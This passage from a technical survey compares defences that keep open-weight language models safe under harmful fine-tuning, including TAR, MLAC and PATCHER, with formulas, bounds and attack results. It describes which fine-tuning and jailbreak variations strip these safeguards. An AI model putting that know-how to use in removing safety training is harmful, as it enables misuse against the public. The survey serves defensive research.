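| Robust basin | $\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_{\text{cap}}(\theta)$ | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-based unlearning, AntiDote, LoX |
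| Information removal | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta)-\beta L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)+\alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$ | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
| Look-ahead | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta')$ | Booster, *Antibody*, CTRAP, MLAC, TAR, KT-IPA |
| Coupling trap | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+L_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$ | SEAM, SDD |

$L_{\text{cap}}$ measures general ability, and $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the loss on harmful answers. The penalty $R_{\text{purge}}$ removes useful structure from the activations on harmful requests. RepNoise does this by pushing those activations towards random noise. A robust-basin defence keeps the model safe under perturbations from a bounded set $\Delta$. T-Vaccine perturbs only selected layers, AntiDote trains against adapters that another network generates, and LoX strengthens the weight changes from safety training without further optimisation.

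In the look-ahead template, $\theta'$ are the weights after a simulated attack, and $R$ specifies how the model should behave with those weights. Booster and CTRAP simulate one attack step, while MLAC and TAR (Tamirisa and colleagues) simulate many. Without simulating an attack, the coupling loss makes the model lose general ability as it learns harmful behaviour. SDD, for example, trains the model to give fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests, so that undoing this training should also disrupt its ability to follow instructions.

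The boundaries between the templates are somewhat loose. KT-IPA combines two of them, and Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote under the robust basin but also describe its training as a look-ahead. The robust-basin formula also doesn't distinguish raising the loss on refusals from following the attacker's gradient. The table still shows that each defence prepares for an attack of limited length, while an attacker who downloads the weights can continue for as long as they choose.

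### When the attacker keeps training

To test the consequence, Zloczower and colleagues applied Vaccine, VAA, SAM-based unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Zephyr 7B. They attacked every defended model with the same harmful data at three learning rates, which gave 72 runs. They also ran the same attacks on the undefended models. At 21 points in each run, a judge model scored the answers to 1,000 harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured capability as the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

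All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end of the attack than at release. Their harmfulness scores rose by 0.372 on average (range 0.022 to 0.520). In most runs, harmfulness rose within the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model at 0.528.

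A rise in harmfulness does not always give the attacker a useful model. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 7B | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr 7B | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 8B | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr 7B | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

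The Vaccine model became more harmful and more capable. With CTRAP, the attack reduced capability as intended, but Zephyr kept most of its capability and became very harmful. Qwen3 with VAA lost so much capability that the attacker gained little.

VAA on Zephyr was the clear exception, as its harmfulness did not exceed 0.069 at any learning rate. However, the defended model's capability at release was 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model, so the defence had already made the model much less useful to both attackers and other users. It is also unclear why VAA worked so much better on Zephyr than on the other models.

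### Why short look-aheads run out

The robust-basin objective limits the loss only within its radius, and continued fine-tuning can carry the weights well beyond it. Fan and colleagues used a radius of 0.01 for SAM-based unlearning, which lets each weight move by only about 0.0000001 if the change is spread evenly over 7 billion weights. A single fine-tuning step with AdamW usually moves a weight much farther. The protection that SAM gave in their experiments must therefore also depend on the loss staying flat outside the radius, which the training may encourage but doesn't guarantee.

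Vaccine, which perturbs activations, has the same limitation. The training perturbation stays within its radius, but the drift $\Delta W\,x$ can grow as fine-tuning changes the weight matrix further.

A penalty on one harmful step can also be small even when later steps lower the loss a lot. Suppose that the harmful loss along the attacker's path is $4-\tfrac12s^2$ and the defender releases the model at $s=0.01$. A simulated step of length 0.1 lowers the loss by only 0.006, so Booster's penalty is almost zero. But each ordinary gradient step with learning rate 0.1 multiplies $s$ by 1.1. The loss has fallen by 0.0003 after 10 steps, 0.69 after 50 and 1.8 after 55.

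If the defender released the model at $s=0.001$ instead, the initial gradient would be ten times smaller, but the attacker would need only about 24 more steps to make the same progress. Optimisers such as AdamW can shorten this delay because they enlarge the updates from small gradients. A self-destructive defence has a similar weakness, because a model that collapses after one simulated step may not stay useless after hundreds of real ones.

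*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, which introduces the defence PATCHER, reaches a similar conclusion by analysing the outer gradient. Part of its bound on the relative error of the first-order gradient grows with the number of attack steps the simulation leaves out. This is an upper bound for small learning rates, so the error could be large but isn't necessarily.

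Zloczower and colleagues' results fit these explanations but do not test them directly. They did not measure when the weights or activations left the region a defence had trained on, or whether training on a larger region would have made the defence last longer. Each run used one random seed, one harmful dataset and one attack objective. The attack repeated the same examples on each pass, so it tested longer training but not a larger set of harmful data. It lasted only three passes, and VAA's success on Zephyr might not hold under a longer attack.

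The comparison may be unfair to some of the defences. Zloczower and colleagues tuned Vaccine, VAA, SAM-based unlearning and SDD for low harmfulness and high capability, but used the last saved versions of Booster and CTRAP. They also adapted SAM-based unlearning from forgetting biology to refusing harmful requests in general. Vaccine and Booster were meant for companies that control the fine-tuning and train on customers' data, of which only a minority is harmful. Zloczower and colleagues instead gave the attacker control over the training and used only harmful examples.

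The attack was mild in that it trained only an adapter. The PATCHER paper reports tests in which the attacker updated all 1.5 billion weights of a model. Vaccine did no better than ordinary safety training in any of nine comparisons, and Booster did better in three, by at most 3.2 percentage points. The developers of a competing defence ran these tests, but the results agree with the finding that one-step defences offer little protection against stronger attacks. Neither Zloczower and colleagues' runs nor their four-model comparison covers RepNoise, SEAM or defences that simulate many attack steps, such as TAR.

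## Training against a simulated fine-tuning attack

A defender can simulate dozens or hundreds of steps of harmful fine-tuning during training and adjust the released weights so that the model still behaves well after the attack. A one-step look-ahead prepares the model only for the beginning of such an attack. Some models trained against longer simulations have withstood attacks several times as long as the simulated ones, but the protection depends heavily on how closely the real attack resembles the simulation.

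### Blocking one task in a small model

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, set out to make a released model useless as a starting point for a chosen harmful task. They call this task blocking. Ideally, an attacker would gain nothing by fine-tuning the released model instead of a model with random weights. With $n$ training examples $D_n$, the attacker's gain is

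$$\mathcal E_n(\theta)=\max_{f\in\mathcal F}M\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_{f\in\mathcal F}M\big(f(\theta_{\text{rand}},D_n)\big),$$

where $f$ is a fine-tuning procedure, $\mathcal F$ is the set of procedures that the attacker can afford to try, and $M$ measures performance on the harmful task. Blocking succeeds if the gain is zero or negative. With plentiful data, even a random model may learn the task, and blocking can then only make the attacker spend more computation. Henderson and colleagues studied the case in which data are scarce.

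Their method is meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). At each update, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for $K$ steps on the harmful task, passing through the weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$. The defender then lowers

$$L_{\text{desired}}(\theta)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_k),$$

which rewards good performance on a useful task and a high harmful loss throughout the attack. The attacker improves as well, because MLAC also trains its initial output layer and its step size to make the attack succeed. Henderson and colleagues used a software library called higher, which differentiates through optimiser steps, so MLAC follows an unrolled meta-gradient.

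When a task has only two answers, a defender can make the harmful loss very high by training the model to always give the wrong one, but an attacker can then simply reverse the model's answers. MLAC closes this loophole by rescaling the attacked model's outputs to fit the correct answers as well as possible before it measures the loss. The rescaling can reverse the outputs or shrink them to zero, where both answers have a probability of 50% and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The defender therefore can't push the rescaled loss above 0.69, and can reach that value only by removing whatever helps to tell the answers apart.

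Henderson and colleagues ran the experiment on BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, using professional biographies labelled with the person's gender and occupation. They tried to block gender prediction while preserving occupation prediction. They replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their" because otherwise even a random model learned to predict gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples.

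After 50,000 updates, the MLAC model was attacked with a search over 50 fine-tuning runs that varied the learning rate, batch size, length and choice of frozen layers. The best run was chosen using the test data, which favours the attack. At every dataset size, the MLAC model learned to predict gender about as badly as a randomly initialised model. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning during training was enough to produce this result, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps. Adversarial censoring, an older method that removes information from the model's activations without simulating fine-tuning, had no visible effect after the attack.

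The MLAC model also learned to predict occupations from fewer examples than the original BERT-tiny, but MLAC had already trained it on that task. The result shows that one set of weights can block one task and support another. It is weak evidence about chat models, where the harmful task is much broader and the defender can't list every version of it in advance.

### TAR's training loop

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), by Tamirisa and colleagues, applies the same idea to Llama 3 8B. Its main version is meant to keep a model from recovering expert knowledge of biology, chemistry or computer security that could help someone build weapons. A second version is meant to preserve refusals.

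TAR starts with a safeguard, which doesn't have to survive fine-tuning. To restrict knowledge, the safeguard assigns a fixed random vector to each token and trains the model's activations on hazardous text to point along those vectors. To preserve refusals, the safeguard can be ordinary refusal training.

The adversarial phase then repeats four operations, 750 times for knowledge restriction and 100 times for refusals:

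1. Sample several attacks that differ in their data or learning rate, and run each for 64 steps from the current weights.
2. At intervals along each attack, for example every four steps, compute the gradient of a tamper-resistance loss on text that the simulated attacker did not train on.
3. Average these gradients into $g_{\text{TR}}$, and compute a second gradient, $g_{\text{retain}}$, that protects the model's general ability.
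4. Discard the attacked weights and update the original ones with $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta(\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,g_{\text{TR}}+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,g_{\text{retain}})$.

Taking several gradients along one attack gives the defender examples of shorter attacks without requiring more attack steps. The retain loss is the cross-entropy on harmless text plus the squared distance between the model's hidden activations and those of an earlier copy of the model.

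TAR represents the attacked weights as $\theta+\Delta(\theta)$ and treats the displacement $\Delta(\theta)$ as a constant in the backward pass, so it does not differentiate through the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues call this a straight-through estimator, and it gives the same gradient as first-order MAML.

The table shows what each phase contributes in the biology experiment. The biology columns give accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics, where random guessing would score 25%. The MMLU column excludes related subjects.

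| Version | MMLU score | Biology before attack | Biology after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both phases | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Training against simulated attacks provides almost all the resistance to fine-tuning. But without the initial safeguard, the released model has more biology knowledge before an attack than after one. This can happen because the tamper-resistance loss applies only at attacked weights, so it doesn't directly restrict the released model.

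### Why raising the attacker's loss failed

In MLAC, the defender minimizes the negative of the attacker's loss. Tamirisa and colleagues tried this with cross-entropy, capped so that it could not grow without limit, but it made only the first few steps of the simulated attack harder. They wanted the attacker's loss to stay high and flat throughout the attack, but this training mostly raised its starting point.

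An attack on a single weight $s$ suggests one reason. If the attacker's loss is $\tfrac12s^2$ and its step size is 0.1, each step multiplies $s$ by 0.9. Releasing the model at $s=2$ instead of $s=1$ raises the initial loss from 0.5 to 2, but after 64 steps the loss is below 0.00001 in both cases, and the slope is about a thousandth of its initial value. When the defender averages first-order gradients over the attack, the early steps therefore contribute most of the average, although raising the loss at those steps hardly affects the final loss.

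To restrict the model's knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues instead rewarded high entropy, or probability spread evenly over all possible tokens. An attack that lowers cross-entropy tends to end where cross-entropy is nearly flat, but entropy can still have a slope there, so the late steps can still give the defender a useful gradient. This would explain why the entropy loss eventually held the attacker back throughout the simulated attack, though Tamirisa and colleagues didn't test the explanation separately.

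The effect lasted well beyond 64 steps. Llama 3 chooses among 128,256 tokens, so its entropy is at most $\log 128{,}256 \approx 11.8$. In one biology attack, entropy stayed near this limit for about 200 steps, and the attacker's cross-entropy never fell below 7 in 1,000 steps. A model with an ordinary unlearning safeguard lost its protection in fewer than 20 steps. When Tamirisa and colleagues varied the simulated attack from 8 to 64 steps, longer simulations kept the loss high for longer in the real attack.

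For refusals, the tamper-resistance loss is the DPO loss, which rewards the attacked model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. It doesn't require the loss on harmful answers to stay high.

### What TAR achieved and what it cost

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biology model against 26 attacks and the other two against 24 each, usually with 500 fine-tuning steps. The attacks differed in optimiser, learning rate, batch size and data, and some trained only an adapter. The table gives average accuracy on hazardous questions after the attacks. RMU is the unlearning method that pushes activations toward a random vector.

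| Subject | Undefended | RMU after attacks | TAR after attacks | MMLU, undefended | MMLU, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The attacks reversed most of RMU's effect but left the TAR models close to chance accuracy in chemistry and computer security. TAR also lowered the MMLU score by 10.6 points on average. A smaller weight on the tamper-resistance loss made this drop smaller. With $\lambda_{\text{TR}}=1$ instead of 4, the biology model scored 62.5% on MMLU and 39.9% on hazardous biology after the attacks.

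When an attack failed to recover the hazardous knowledge, the TAR model usually lost general ability. That makes the model less useful to an attacker, but it could also harm an ordinary user whose training data include some hazardous text. Fine-tuning on clean data still worked. Training the biology model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its hazardous biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

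Protection was less consistent against attacks that used adapters or unfamiliar learning rates. An attack that combined harmless and hazardous data defeated an early version of the model, raising biology accuracy to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step attack of this kind to the training, accuracy under the 500-step version of the attack was 29.7%. The defender can repair a known weakness, but an attacker who finds a new one after release can exploit it immediately.

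TAR was much less successful at preserving refusals. After five attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average against TAR and 72.5% against the original Llama model. Before any attack, the TAR model was easier to jailbreak than the original, with success rates of 31.4% and 14.7%. TAR also lowered the model's conversation rating from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted MLAC to Llama 3, capping the cross-entropy loss because training diverged without the cap. In biology, the adapted model scored 50.6% on hazardous questions after the attacks and 49.1% on MMLU, worse than TAR on both. Because the changes to MLAC were substantial, this comparison is mainly evidence about the choice of loss and doesn't show whether MLAC's unrolled gradient is better or worse than TAR's first-order one.

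### How durable the protection was

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues tested whether TAR and RepNoise withstood plausible variations of the original attacks. According to Zloczower and colleagues, changing the random seed, training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt template or data could overturn the original conclusions. Some of these changes require no skill from the attacker. For example, a different random seed may only change the order in which the model sees the training examples.

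Tamirisa and colleagues found two errors in their first release. The data meant to preserve general ability contained a significant amount of hazardous material, which left the model vulnerable to prompting alone. The training software had also replaced their specified random seeds with a default, so the test attacks presented examples in orders that the simulated attacks had already used. The tests therefore didn't measure how well the defence handled a new order.

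They cleaned the data, trained new models and repeated the attacks with corrected seeds. The knowledge-restriction results above come from these new models. The weakness to prompts disappeared, and the attacker's loss stayed high for 500 steps in nearly all attacks. Between 500 and 1,000 steps, the result varied with the order of the examples, which confirms the finding of Qi and colleagues that longer attacks can have very different outcomes. An attacker can run the same attack several times and keep the best result, so the average over random seeds overstates the protection.

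### A network that generates the attack

AntiDote (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2025) replaces the simulated fine-tuning run with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. The hypernetwork generates a harmful adapter for the model being trained. According to Zloczower and colleagues, it bases the adapter on the model's activations.

The adapter changes a weight matrix $W$ by a low-rank product,

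$$W'=W+BA,$$

where $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ equally few rows. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a full change has about 16.8 million numbers. A change of rank 16 has about 131,000, which is a far more manageable output for a network.

Training alternates between the hypernetwork, which learns to generate adapters that make the model harmful, and the model, which learns to stay safe with those adapters in place. AntiDote resembles training against an attacking language model in that the attacker keeps what it has learned from one round to the next. But an adapter consists of continuous numbers rather than sampled text, so gradients can pass from the model's loss into the hypernetwork.

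The hypernetwork produces an attack in one pass instead of dozens of fine-tuning steps, which makes it practical to create a new attack for every update. The attack also depends on the model's weights through that single pass, so its gradient with respect to those weights should in principle be easier to compute than a long product of Jacobians.

The hypernetwork may still learn to make changes unlike those of real fine-tuning. An attacker who updates all the weights can also make changes that no low-rank adapter can express. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* counts AntiDote among the defences designed mainly for adapter attacks. Neither that paper's experiments nor those of Zloczower and colleagues included AntiDote, so they don't show how it compares with the other defences under the same attack.

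### One attack for a thousand updates

TAR simulates new attacks for every update, which limits how long each one can be. PATCHER, which a group based mainly at Tsinghua University introduced in June 2026, runs a longer attack and reuses its result. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights at the start of a round. The simulated attacker fine-tunes them on harmful data for 300 steps and reaches $\theta_{\text{att}}$. The defender records the displacement

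$$\delta=\theta_{\text{att}}-\theta_0$$

and returns to $\theta_0$. For the next 1,000 steps, it keeps $\delta$ fixed and lowers

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the cross-entropy on safe answers to harmful requests. The first term trains the model to refuse after the attack and the second to refuse before it. The next round begins with a new attack on the updated weights.

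The main experiments ran for 15 rounds, with a total of 4,500 attack steps and 15,000 defence steps. Running a new 300-step attack for every defence step would have taken 4.5 million attack steps. PATCHER sets $\alpha$ to 0.5. Larger values gave more protection, but at $\alpha=1$ training could become unstable and leave the model incoherent.

As training went on, the loss on safe answers rose more slowly during each new simulated attack. This suggests that a displacement computed for one set of weights still helped against later attacks, which start from different weights and use different random examples. The loss on harmful answers also stayed higher than after plain fine-tuning on safe answers, although the defender's objective does not directly include that loss.

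### How far off the gradient can be

PATCHER treats the displacement as a constant, so its gradient ignores how a change in the released weights would alter the attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* gives two bounds on the resulting error. Let $z_T(\theta)$ be the weights after $T$ steps of gradient descent on the harmful loss, starting from $\theta$. If the real attack has $T_{\text{test}}$ steps, the correct gradient is $g^*=\nabla_\theta L_{\text{safe}}(z_{T_{\text{test}}}(\theta))$. For an approximate gradient $\hat g$, the relative error is

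$$\sigma=\frac{\|\hat g-g^*\|}{\|g^*\|}.$$

A small enough step against $\hat g$ is guaranteed to lower the loss after the attack if $\sigma$ is below 1, but not if $\sigma$ is 1 or above.

The first bound covers a defender who simulates $T_{\text{train}}\le T_{\text{test}}$ steps and uses the first-order gradient at the end of the simulation:

$$\sigma\;\le\;\eta\big(M_-T_{\text{test}}+M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big)+O(\eta^2).$$

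Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change. The proof assumes that the harmful gradient is at most $G$ times as long as the safe gradient in the part of the attack that the simulation leaves out.

A longer simulation shrinks the term containing $T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}}$, which disappears if the training and test attacks are equally long. The term $\eta M_-T_{\text{test}}$ remains, because it comes from dropping the Jacobians, and it grows with the length of the attack. For matched attacks of length $T$, the full bound is $(1-\eta M_-)^{-T}-1$. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and 2,000 steps, this is below 1 only if $M_-$ is less than about 35.

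The remaining error can be large. In the earlier two-weight example, the first-order gradient has a relative error of 4.8 when the defender simulates all ten steps of the attack, compared with 4.0 when it simulates only one. Lengthening the simulation therefore tightens the upper bound but can make the actual gradient less accurate.

The second bound concerns reuse. It assumes that the simulated and real attacks both have $T$ steps and that the defender has used the same displacement for $k$ updates:

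$$\sigma\;\le\;B_\eta+\eta^2M_-M_+Tk+O(\eta^3),\qquad B_\eta=(1-\eta M_-)^{-T}-1.$$

$B_\eta$ is the error for matched attacks without reuse. Reuse adds a term with a factor of $\eta^2$, because the defender's weights move only a little in $k$ updates and the displacement changes by only a small fraction of that movement. This term is small if $T$ and $k$ stay fixed while the learning rate shrinks, but in PATCHER's experiments $Tk$ is 300,000. To leading order, the reuse term is $\eta M_+k$ times as large as $B_\eta$, so with a learning rate of 0.00001 and $k = 1{,}000$, it exceeds $B_\eta$ when $M_+$ is above 100.

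Both proofs assume plain gradient descent, the same learning rate for the attack and the defence, and the same harmful data in training and testing. The experiments used AdamW, whose steps have different Jacobians, so the numerical examples above can't be applied to the trained models. The reuse bound also requires the simulated and test attacks to be equally long, but the experiments simulated 300 steps and tested 2,000. The bounds give a reason to try long, reusable attacks, but only experiments can show whether they work.

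### PATCHER's results

The main test used Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small language model. The attacker updated all its weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. The table gives attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests after this training.

| Training | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning on safe answers | 56.0% | 38.8% | 58.6% |
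| Vaccine | 72.6% | 48.5% | 71.7% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 43.4% | 63.9% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 79.6% | 93.5% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

PATCHER gave little protection when the simulated attack ran for 50 steps. Its performance improved quickly as the simulation grew to 300 steps, then levelled off. The results up to 300 steps agree with the first bound. The developers suggest that longer simulations stop helping because the training and test data differ, so the simulated attack diverges from the test attack.

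Reusing each displacement for many updates weakened the defense. With 200, 500 and 1,000 updates per displacement, the attack success rate was 8.8%, 11.0% and 18.2% on AdvBench; 16.6%, 18.8% and 26.5% on HEx-PHI; and 13.9%, 12.5% and 18.1% on BeaverTails. Going from 200 to 500 updates did little harm, but going to 1,000, the number used in the main experiments, roughly doubled the AdvBench rate compared with 200.

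PATCHER also tests a version that runs the attack and the defence in parallel, so the defender uses displacements based on attacks against an older copy of the model. This barely changed the AdvBench rate, at 19.0%, but raised the BeaverTails rate from 18.1% to 26.1%.

Training against changes to the weights also helped against jailbreak prompts. GCG succeeded 15.0% of the time against PATCHER, compared with 53.5% after plain fine-tuning and 47.0% after LAT. PATCHER and LAT performed about equally against PAIR, which succeeded 53.5% and 55.0% of the time, respectively.

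### How much weight the comparison can bear

PATCHER's developers ran all the rival methods themselves, and their TAR result needs particular caution. They set TAR's loss weight $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ to 4. Tamirisa and colleagues used that value for biology and computer security, but used 0.1 for refusals. PATCHER's developers also ran 250 outer steps instead of 100. Their TAR model performed far worse than plain fine-tuning, but this may reflect poor settings more than a weakness of the method.

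Their tests on larger models support this suspicion. They ran out of memory when training TAR on Llama 3 8B, so they used the model that Tamirisa and colleagues had released. The table compares AdvBench success rates after the attack.

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.2% | 92.4% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.7% | 80.8% | 56.4% |

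The released TAR model did better than plain fine-tuning on AdvBench and HEx-PHI, but not on BeaverTails. PATCHER remained the best method on all three models, but even with it, more than half of the AdvBench requests succeeded on Llama 3. Results on the small main model therefore overstate the protection to expect on a larger one.

The size of PATCHER's lead also depends on which language model judges the answers. The main results use Qwen3-Max as the judge, which rates harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a rating of 5 counts as a successful attack. The next table shows results for Qwen2.5 1.5B, averaged over the three sets of requests.

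| Judge | Plain fine-tuning | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 16.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4% | 15.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.5% | 11.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5% | 10.2% |

PATCHER does best with every judge, but its lead shrinks from 30 points to between 3 and 6. In a check on 650 answers, Qwen3-Max labelled 139 harmful and a student labelled 137, although they often disagreed about which ones. This suggests Qwen3-Max's overall rate is reasonable, but one student's labels aren't enough to settle such a large disagreement between judges.

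The defence was weaker when the attacker's data differed from the data used in the simulation. After fine-tuning on Toxic-DPO, a different collection of harmful conversations, the AdvBench rate was 71.4% for PATCHER and 76.1% for plain fine-tuning. Protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew, but on a dataset of fixed size, PATCHER kept its lead as the number of attack steps increased.

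Changing the optimisation could be just as damaging. At five times the default learning rate, the average attack success rate against PATCHER rose to 64.4%, compared with 79.9% for plain fine-tuning. When the attacker began with DPO, which makes refusals less likely as well as making harmful answers more likely, PATCHER had almost no advantage. Its averages in two settings were 44.6% and 42.1%, compared with 46.8% and 40.7% for plain fine-tuning. Its developers propose simulating several learning rates, optimisers and losses, much as TAR already samples several attacks. This would cover more known attacks, but an attacker could still choose a different one after the model's release.

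## What each method costs in time and memory

For a simulated attack of 64 steps, the exact outer gradient takes about four times as much computation as the first-order approximation. When the attack changes all the weights, the first-order method stores one extra copy of the model in memory, while a straightforward calculation of the exact gradient stores 64. Defenders can reduce the number of copies, but most ways of doing so require more computation or give a less accurate gradient.

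### Counting gradient calculations

A convenient unit of compute is one forward and backward pass over a batch, which gives one gradient. Plain training takes one unit per update. A single-step method takes about two, one to find the perturbation and one to update the weights. A method with $K$ inner steps and a first-order outer gradient takes $K+1$.

Full unrolling also needs a Hessian-vector product for every inner step. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, estimate how much computation this takes by counting the matrix multiplications in a linear layer, since these dominate the computation in their models. For a layer with inputs $X$ and weights $W$, the forward pass takes one multiplication, $XW$. The backward pass takes two more, one for the gradient with respect to $X$ and one for the gradient with respect to $W$, so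 an ordinary gradient takes three. A Hessian-vector product takes about nine, or three times as many.

The nine multiplications include the three for the inner gradient. A defender who keeps the intermediate results of every inner step has already done those three, so each Hessian-vector product adds only two units. The attack takes $K$ units, the gradient at its end point takes one, and the Hessian-vector products take $2K$, for a total of $3K+1$. If the defender discards the intermediate results to save memory, each product takes three units and the total is $4K+1$.

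| Method | Units per update | $K=1$ | $K=10$ | $K=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First-order outer gradient | $K+1$ | 2 | 11 | 65 |
| Full unrolling, intermediate results kept | $3K+1$ | 4 | 31 | 193 |
| Full unrolling, inner gradients recomputed | $4K+1$ | 5 | 41 | 257 |

These are rough counts. They leave out element-by-element operations, optimiser updates and the time that a GPU spends moving data.

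Unrolling with central differences also takes $3K+1$ units, since each Hessian-vector product then needs two ordinary gradients, but it doesn't require stored intermediate results.

A series of ordinary gradient steps can also carry some second-order information. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such steps in pretraining to make the gradients of different data sources point the same way. Its optimiser takes $K$ short steps, each on a randomly chosen source, and uses the total displacement as its outer gradient. It calculates each gradient at weights that the earlier steps have moved, so the displacement reflects the curvature of the losses without computing a Hessian. The $K$ steps take $K$ units, the same as averaging $K$ gradients, but they have to run one after another. The experiments used models with up to 3 billion weights. SEAM needs harmful and benign gradients to oppose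 each other, so it couldn't use this method unchanged.

### Searching embeddings instead of tokens

An attack on the embeddings needs gradients with respect to each layer's inputs but not to its weights. This leaves two of the three multiplications, so an inner step takes about two thirds of a unit. If the attack starts halfway up the network, as LAT allows, each step can skip the lower layers and takes about a third of a unit.

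If all texts are equally long, CAT needs about twice as much computation as plain training. Its attack takes ten inner steps but runs only on harmful requests, which make up one eighth of the training examples. Let one unit be the computation that plain training needs for one example. For every eight examples, CAT's attack takes about 6.7 units, the two safety losses take 2 and the seven ordinary examples take 7. The total is about 15.7 units, compared with 8 for plain training.

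Searching for tokens takes far more computation, because GCG tests many candidate suffixes at every step. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, a fairly short version of GCG runs for 50 steps with 256 candidates each, which takes 12,800 forward passes per request. Each forward pass needs one multiplication per layer instead of three, so the total is nearly 4,300 units, more than 600 times as many as CAT's ten steps. Jain and colleagues gave a maximum of 513,000 evaluations, or about 171,000 units.

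The saving in actual training depends on how often the defender runs the search, but it can still be large, as in the 700-fold difference between R2D2 and the combined method of Sheshadri and colleagues.

### Why unrolling fills the memory

To calculate the exact gradient, we have to work backwards through the attack, using the weights from every inner step. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB in 16-bit form. A 64-step attack goes through 64 sets of weights before the final set, and storing them takes 1,024 GB. That would take thirteen 80 GB GPUs, not counting memory for activations.

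Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, describe the peak memory of the standard method as growing in proportion to

$$K\,(|A|+|\theta|+|\upsilon|),$$

where $|A|$ is the size of the activations in one inner step, $|\theta|$ is the size of the weights and $|\upsilon|$ is the size of the optimiser's internal state. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight. If these are also in 16-bit form, each step takes 48 GB and 64 steps take 3,072 GB.

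A first-order method doesn't need this history, so it needs only one extra copy of the model, to hold the original weights, however many steps the attack takes.

Attacks that perturb embeddings need less memory because the search changes only the perturbation, not the weights. For a request of 100 tokens with 4,096 numbers per embedding, one perturbation takes about 0.8 MB. Unrolling still has to keep or recompute the activations of every step, but it doesn't need more copies of the model. SALT's exact gradient, which covers only one or two inner steps on embeddings, is therefore much more practical than an exact gradient through a long fine-tuning attack.

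### Storing fewer steps

Checkpointing saves only some of the inner states and recomputes the others when the backward calculation reaches them. If the defender of the 8-billion-weight model saves the weights at every eighth step of a 64-step attack, it keeps eight copies. To work backwards through a stretch of eight steps, the defender starts at that stretch's checkpoint and repeats seven steps, storing the weights after each one. It stores at most 15 copies at once, or 240 GB. Across all eight stretches, the repeated steps add up to 56 units.

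REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), applies this idea recursively. It divides the run into segments and saves the state at the start of each. To recover the states inside a segment, it divides that segment in the same way. The number of stored states then grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the gradient is still exact. For example, if the defender repeatedly splits a 64-step attack in half, storing 7 states is enough, but recomputing the others takes up to 192 repeated steps.

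Recomputation works only if the repeated steps give the same weights as before, so the defender has to reuse the same batches and random choices. Software that adds numbers in a varying order can cause small discrepancies. Reversible learning, an older alternative, computes each state from the one that followed it instead of storing any.

Truncation saves both time and memory but makes the gradient inexact. If the defender keeps only the last two Jacobians, the calculation needs the weights at those two steps and the original weights, which take up 48 GB in total.

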